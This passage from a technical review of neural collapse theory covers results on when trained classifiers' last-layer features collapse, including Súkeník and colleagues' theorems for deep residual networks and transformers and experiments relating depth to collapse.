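A second hidden layer removes most of these restrictions. If the first layer is random and wide enough, its outputs for the N examples are linearly independent as long as no two inputs are parallel, and the next layer can then collapse them. The required width is on the order of N log N times a factor that depends on the data. For CIFAR-10, N log N alone is about 540,000.

These results concern the best solutions, but Hong and Ling also trained two-layer networks on two Gaussian classes for 100,000 epochs by stochastic gradient descent. At a noise level of 0.18‖μ‖, NC1 fell below 10⁻⁴ for every input dimension they tried from 1.3n upwards. At 0.8‖μ‖ or more, adding dimensions no longer lowered NC1, although it made exact collapse possible. Three-layer networks trained on part of Fashion-MNIST collapsed further when the first layer was wider, but they remained measurably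 short of the optimum even with 20,000 units.

### Collapse without a useful signal

Hong and Ling use the same Gaussian data to calculate test error for a simplified classifier with two hidden units, one for each class. When the noise is low enough for the bound above, some collapsed classifiers have a test error of order 1/n². When p is at least 2n log n, collapse is possible at any noise level, but the test error of every collapsed classifier of this type approaches one half as the noise grows.

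This shows that collapse can coexist with near-chance performance, but not that collapse causes it. With a thousand examples per class, 20,000 input dimensions and σ = 2‖μ‖, the leading terms of the lower bound give an error of about 31%. A classifier built from the exact μ would also be wrong about 31% of the time because the two clusters overlap that much, so nearly all of the guaranteed error in this example comes from noise. The bound applies even to the best collapsed classifier, so the one that training finds could do worse.

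Wu and Mondelli also prove a positive result for their three-layer network. They assume that a hyperplane separates each class from the others by a fixed margin for all possible inputs, not just the training set. After a two-stage training procedure, NC1 falls below any chosen level, and the test error is at most of order log(N)/√N with high probability. This result also depends mainly on the separation of the classes, since collapse and low test error occur together because the data allow both.

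### What gradient flow finds with one hidden layer

Min and colleagues analyze the training of a two-layer ReLU network without biases. They use gradient flow on cross-entropy, or a similar loss for two classes, with small initial weights and no weight decay. The data must be orthogonally separable, meaning that two inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one otherwise. Raw images cannot satisfy this because their pixel values, and therefore their inner products, are never negative. After subtracting the average image, the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2 satisfy it approximately.

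In the first of two training phases, all the weights stay small but change direction. The input weights of each hidden unit turn towards the average input of one class, or the unit stops responding to any example. A unit that points towards one class has a positive output for that class and zero for all the others, because inputs from different classes have negative inner products. The features of different classes are therefore never non-zero in the same entry, so they are at right angles.

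From then on, the loss splits into one part for each class, and each part trains a separate linear network. Earlier results by Ji and Telgarsky show that gradient flow on such a network favours matrices of rank one that give the largest margin. In the limit, after dividing all the weights by their total norm, the features of class k are

h = s_k (u_k · x) φ_k,

where u_k is the direction with the largest margin for the class, φ_k is a fixed unit vector and s_k is a positive number. The features of a class end up on a single ray, but their lengths still depend on the inputs. No training method could avoid this in every case. If a class contains an image x and a copy 2x that is twice as bright, a ReLU network without biases always gives the second image a feature twice as long.

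Dividing each feature by its length would make the collapse exact. Min and colleagues tested a related change by placing RMSNorm, which rescales a vector to a fixed root-mean-square size, before the two-layer ReLU classifier of a ResNet-18. This clearly strengthened the collapse in direction on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The data also affect the classifier, whose weight vectors align with the centred class means but form an exact simplex ETF only if all classes have equally large margins.

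For two classes, a small random initialization meets the theorem's conditions with high probability, provided the input and output weights of each unit have equal norms. With more classes, the conditions are much stricter. For ten classes with inputs of equal length, the separation condition requires any two examples of a class to have a cosine above about 0.73, because K directions cannot all have pairwise cosines below −1/(K−1). The output weights of every unit must also start with a cosine of at least 0.94 to the ideal direction for one class, so the initialization already assigns each unit to a class. Min and colleagues believe that the separation condition is an artefact of the proof, and they suggest initializing the units from training examples and their labels to satisfy the condition on the output weights.

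### Why a second linear layer produces NC1

A classifier can fit all its labels without using every direction in feature space. If its weights are W = (1, 0), the features (1, 3) and (1, −5) get the same score, so reducing the training error does not bring them together. Weight decay removes the variation in the unused directions if the layer that produces the features is also linear.

Suppose H = AG, where A is a weight matrix and G contains the outputs of the layer before it. At a critical point of the penalised loss,

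WᵀΓGᵀ = −λA,

with Γ again the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. Each column of A is therefore a combination of the rows of W, so the features have no component that W ignores. If the scores are close to the one-hot labels, with WH = Y + E for a small error E, it follows that

H = W†Y + W†E.

All columns of Y from the same class are equal, so only the second term contributes to within-class scatter. A small error gives nearly complete NC1, unless W has a very small singular value that makes W† large. This argument does not work in the same way if a ReLU follows A, as in many standard networks.

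Wu and Mondelli use this mechanism in the mean-field regime, where the first layer is so wide that a probability distribution over units replaces the list of individual weights. Their network has a linear layer of fixed width and then the classifier after this first layer. They train with squared error, weight decay and a small amount of noise. The main difficulty is to show that the training error becomes small, because the loss is not jointly convex in W and the distribution. They prove that gradient flow fits the labels closely before it moves far from its starting point, and that the penalised loss stays low afterwards. If the penalties and noise are weak enough, NC1 then falls below any chosen level and is below it at almost all later times. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, such as tanh, and scores multiplied by a large fixed factor.

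### From NC1 to NC2 and NC3 in deep networks

Jacot and colleagues allow any number of nonlinear layers, followed by at least two linear ones. Instead of a critical point, they require low training error and balanced linear layers. Two neighbouring linear layers are balanced if

W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1} = W_l W_lᵀ.

For the last two layers, this balance again keeps the features within the directions that the classifier uses, and NC1 follows as before. Weight decay produces the balance under gradient flow by shrinking the difference between the two sides in proportion to e^(−2λt), regardless of the data. With λ = 0.0005, the difference falls by a factor of e every 1,000 units of time.

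They then prove that gradient descent with weight decay on squared error reaches such a solution. The first layer must have at least N units, no layer after the second may be wider than the one before it, and the activation must be a smooth function whose slope stays between a positive constant and 1. The initial weights must be large in most layers and small in the second. The training error falls exponentially to a level of order λ, and the linear layers then become balanced over a longer phase of order 1/λ. The first layer would need 50,000 units for CIFAR-10, but the theorem covers all of training from initialization to NC1.

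NC2 and NC3 depend on the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero singular value. If the ratio is 1, WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity and W† is a multiple of Wᵀ. The class means, which are the columns of W†, are then orthogonal to each other, and each is parallel to its class's weight vector. Balance makes the ratio approach 1 as the number of linear layers grows. If the product of M linear layers has condition number κ, the last layer has condition number κ^(1/M). For κ = 100, this is 10 with two linear layers, about 2.5 with five and about 1.26 with twenty.

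The remaining task is to keep κ from growing with M, and the theorem about gradient descent does not do that. Jacot and colleagues give two other arguments:

- At a global minimum, κ has a bound that does not depend on M, provided the nonlinear layers can reproduce the labels and λ is small enough. Setting the linear layers to the identity is then a cheap solution, and a badly conditioned product would need larger weights. (Their bound on the last layer's condition number prints the number of nonlinear layers in the exponent, but the argument gives the number of linear ones.)
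- Gradient descent with step size η tends to stay where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is about 2/η or less. Badly conditioned linear layers raise this eigenvalue, so large steps should exclude them. This tendency is well supported by experiments but lacks a general proof.

Their experiments used one to six linear layers on top of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Adding linear layers improved NC2 in the last layer but had little effect on NC1, as the theory predicts. This result is restricted to squared error. With cross-entropy, low-rank solutions can be better than collapse even when the layers are linear, so adding linear layers does not necessarily bring the network closer to a simplex ETF.

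### A model for the end of a residual network

Residual networks allow a theorem without extra linear layers. In the simplest network that Súkeník and colleagues analyse, block l turns a vector h into

LN(h + ReLU(W_l h + b_l)).

LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the resulting entries sum to zero and the vector has length √d. The last layer then applies W to get the scores. Weight decay applies to W and the matrices W_l, but not to the biases or the first layer, which maps the input to d dimensions.

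The penalised loss of this network has two parts. One contains the training loss and the penalty on W, and the other is (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖², the penalty on all the blocks. Súkeník and colleagues keep only the first part and let the features vary freely, which gives the generalised unconstrained feature model:

minimise 𝓛(WH, Y) + (λ/2)‖W‖²

over all W and H for which

- every feature has length √d and entries that add up to zero, and
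- identical inputs have identical features.

Here 𝓛 can be any continuous, non-negative loss. Layer normalisation imposes the first condition, so this version needs no penalty on H. The inputs enter the problem only through the second condition.

If the classes are of equal size and d is larger than K, the best solutions of this problem are the collapsed ones for both cross-entropy and squared error. With squared error and no bias, the correct class gets the score d/(d + λK). For ten classes, 64 dimensions and λ = 0.005, the score is 0.999.

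The network's loss cannot be lower than the minimum of the generalised model, because the penalty on the blocks only adds to the loss. If the blocks can produce the optimal features with a negligible penalty, the network's minimum loss is therefore nearly equal to the generalised model's. The best network's last layer and features are then nearly optimal in the generalised model, and Súkeník and colleagues prove that nearly optimal solutions are close to exactly optimal ones.

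### How depth makes features cheap

To see why the cost vanishes, consider a network with a single number in each layer, no biases and no normalisation. It has to multiply its input by e^a. With L residual blocks that all use the same weight w, this requires (1 + w)^L = e^a, so w is about a/L for large L. The sum of the squared weights is about

L · (a/L)² = a²/L,

which goes to zero as L grows. Splitting the task into ten times as many steps makes each weight ten times smaller and its square a hundred times smaller, so the total falls by a factor of ten.

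The table gives the exact sums of squared weights for multiplying by 10, where a is about 2.3. It also includes an ordinary network, with w^L = 10, and residual blocks with two weights each, for which (1 + w²)^L = 10.

| Layers or blocks L | Residual, one weight per block | Residual, two weights per block | No residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 18 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 5.2 | 15.8 |
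| 100 | 0.054 | 4.7 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 0.0053 | 4.6 | 1,005 |

A residual block passes a number on unchanged with a weight of zero. Without residual connections, even this requires a weight of 1 in every layer, so the penalty on the weights eventually grows with depth.

The same idea works for a whole training set. Súkeník and colleagues draw a smooth path from each example's starting position to its optimal feature, on the sphere that layer normalisation defines. A group of blocks then moves one example along its path while the others stay in place. Each block's weight matrix has rank one, and the block moves only vectors close to the moving example's current position, because a negative bias makes the ReLU output zero for all others. Once every example is near its target, further blocks pull the examples of each class closer together. Doubling the number of blocks halves the size of each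 step, so the total penalty falls roughly as 1/L, as in the example with one number.

This construction proves that the cost vanishes, but it needs an absurd number of blocks. Their bound on the penalty for the first stage is

32π² dλN/(Bm²),

where B is the number of blocks for each example and m measures how well the paths avoid the other examples. For CIFAR-10 with d = 64, λ = 0.005 and m = 0.1, which is a generous value, pushing this bound below 0.1 takes about 5 × 10⁹ blocks per example and 2.5 × 10¹⁴ in total. An efficient network would move many examples with the same block, so the optimum at realistic depths may be far closer to collapse than the bound suggests. Súkeník and colleagues name better constructions as a task for future work.

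### What the theorem guarantees

As L goes to infinity with λ fixed, the last layer and features of every best network approach the set of optimal solutions of the generalised model. For ResNets, this result requires at least four feature dimensions. If identical inputs always have the same label, the limit under cross-entropy or squared error is neural collapse.

With L blocks, the penalty on the blocks is of order 1/L, so the best network's loss exceeds the minimum of the generalised model by at most that order. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the optimal set. The best network's distance from that set is therefore at most of order L^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes about four times as many blocks.

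The theorem answers the objection that ‖H‖² misjudges the penalty for producing features, at least for the networks it covers. Separating two nearly identical photographs of different classes carries a large penalty at a fixed depth, but this penalty becomes negligible with enough blocks. The inputs then no longer affect the best features, except that identical inputs must have the same feature vector.

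The objections about training remain, because the theorem does not show that gradient descent finds a best network. Shared weights still affect the path of training by making the features of similar inputs move together. The theorem does not support any conclusion about test data either, because its construction moves the training examples one at a time and so works equally well with random labels. Standard image ResNets also differ from the theorem's networks because they use convolutions and usually batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate across a batch of examples instead of fixing the length of each feature.

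Residual connections change the conclusion about deep neural collapse. The low-rank bias of the deep UFM arises because every layer has to reproduce the features. With residual connections, the best solution can use collapsed features from the start and set all the later blocks to zero. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that in a full network, any fixed number of final layers approaches collapse as the total depth grows, though NC3 has to be defined differently there. It is not known whether a fixed fraction of the layers does too.

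### Blocks with two weight matrices

The result is weaker for most ResNets and transformers, because each of their blocks has at least two linear layers. In the example with one number, the correction is now w² instead of w, so the weight must be about √(a/L), and the total penalty approaches 2a instead of zero. Making the steps smaller no longer reduces the total penalty, because each correction and its penalty shrink at the same rate.

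Súkeník and colleagues let the weight decay in the blocks shrink faster than 1/log L as the depth L grows, while keeping the penalty on the last layer fixed. Under this assumption, the best networks approach the generalised model. The researchers also give a dataset for which collapse is not the limit if weight decay in the blocks stays constant, so the assumption is necessary for a theorem that covers all data. The result also fails if the penalty on the last layer vanishes together with the others, because the penalty for producing the features then remains comparable to the penalty on W. It is still unknown what the best features look like under constant weight decay in the kind of block that practitioners use most.

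### Transformers and language

A transformer block also contains attention, which lets each token collect information from earlier ones. Súkeník and colleagues extend both theorems to transformers with one attention head per block. The results depend on the number of matrices in the fully connected part, but not on the number in the attention part.

If the attention weights go to zero, each token attends equally to all tokens up to its own position, and a plain average does not record their order. At the last position, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would differ only in the current word. The proof avoids this by using the embedding, which has no weight decay, to scale each token by a power of two that depends on its position. The average then contains a binary code for the whole context, so different contexts start from different vectors, and the blocks can move each one to its target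 as in a ResNet. For convenience, the proof assumes at least 2V + 2 dimensions for a vocabulary of V tokens. For the smallest GPT-2 model, that would be about 100,000 dimensions instead of 768. Súkeník and colleagues state that a bound independent of V is possible.

The theorem implies collapse only if every context has a single correct label, which is reasonable for tasks such as spam detection but not for language pretraining. Without this condition, transformers still approach the best solution of the generalised model, but that solution is usually not collapsed. Earlier results for next-token prediction and unequal classes do not transfer automatically, because most of them penalise the features or let them grow instead of fixing their length. Someone would first have to solve the generalised model for these cases, and the theorem would then extend the solution to deep transformers.

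### Do deeper networks collapse more?

Súkeník and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training networks of 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 blocks with cross-entropy loss. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. All networks had 64 dimensions, and they trained each one for 5,000 epochs, with five random starts for each setting. Weight decay was 0.005 for blocks with one linear layer and 0.005/L for blocks with two.

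NC1, NC2 and NC3 improved with depth for ResNets and transformers. At larger depths the improvement roughly followed a power of L, especially for ResNets, which fits the form of the predicted rate. The theorem covers only the best solutions, but the trend also appeared in solutions found by gradient descent, at depths far below those of the construction.

The experiments with one linear layer per block test the effect of depth more cleanly, because only depth changed. In the ResNets with two linear layers per block, weight decay fell as depth increased, so the effects of depth and weight decay cannot be separated. Some of the transformers trained on IMDB were unstable, and the reported averages include only the runs that converged. The weight decay of 0.005 is ten times the value that Papyan and colleagues used on most of their datasets. Comparing networks of different depths with standard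 two-layer blocks and constant weight decay would test the case that the theorem leaves open.
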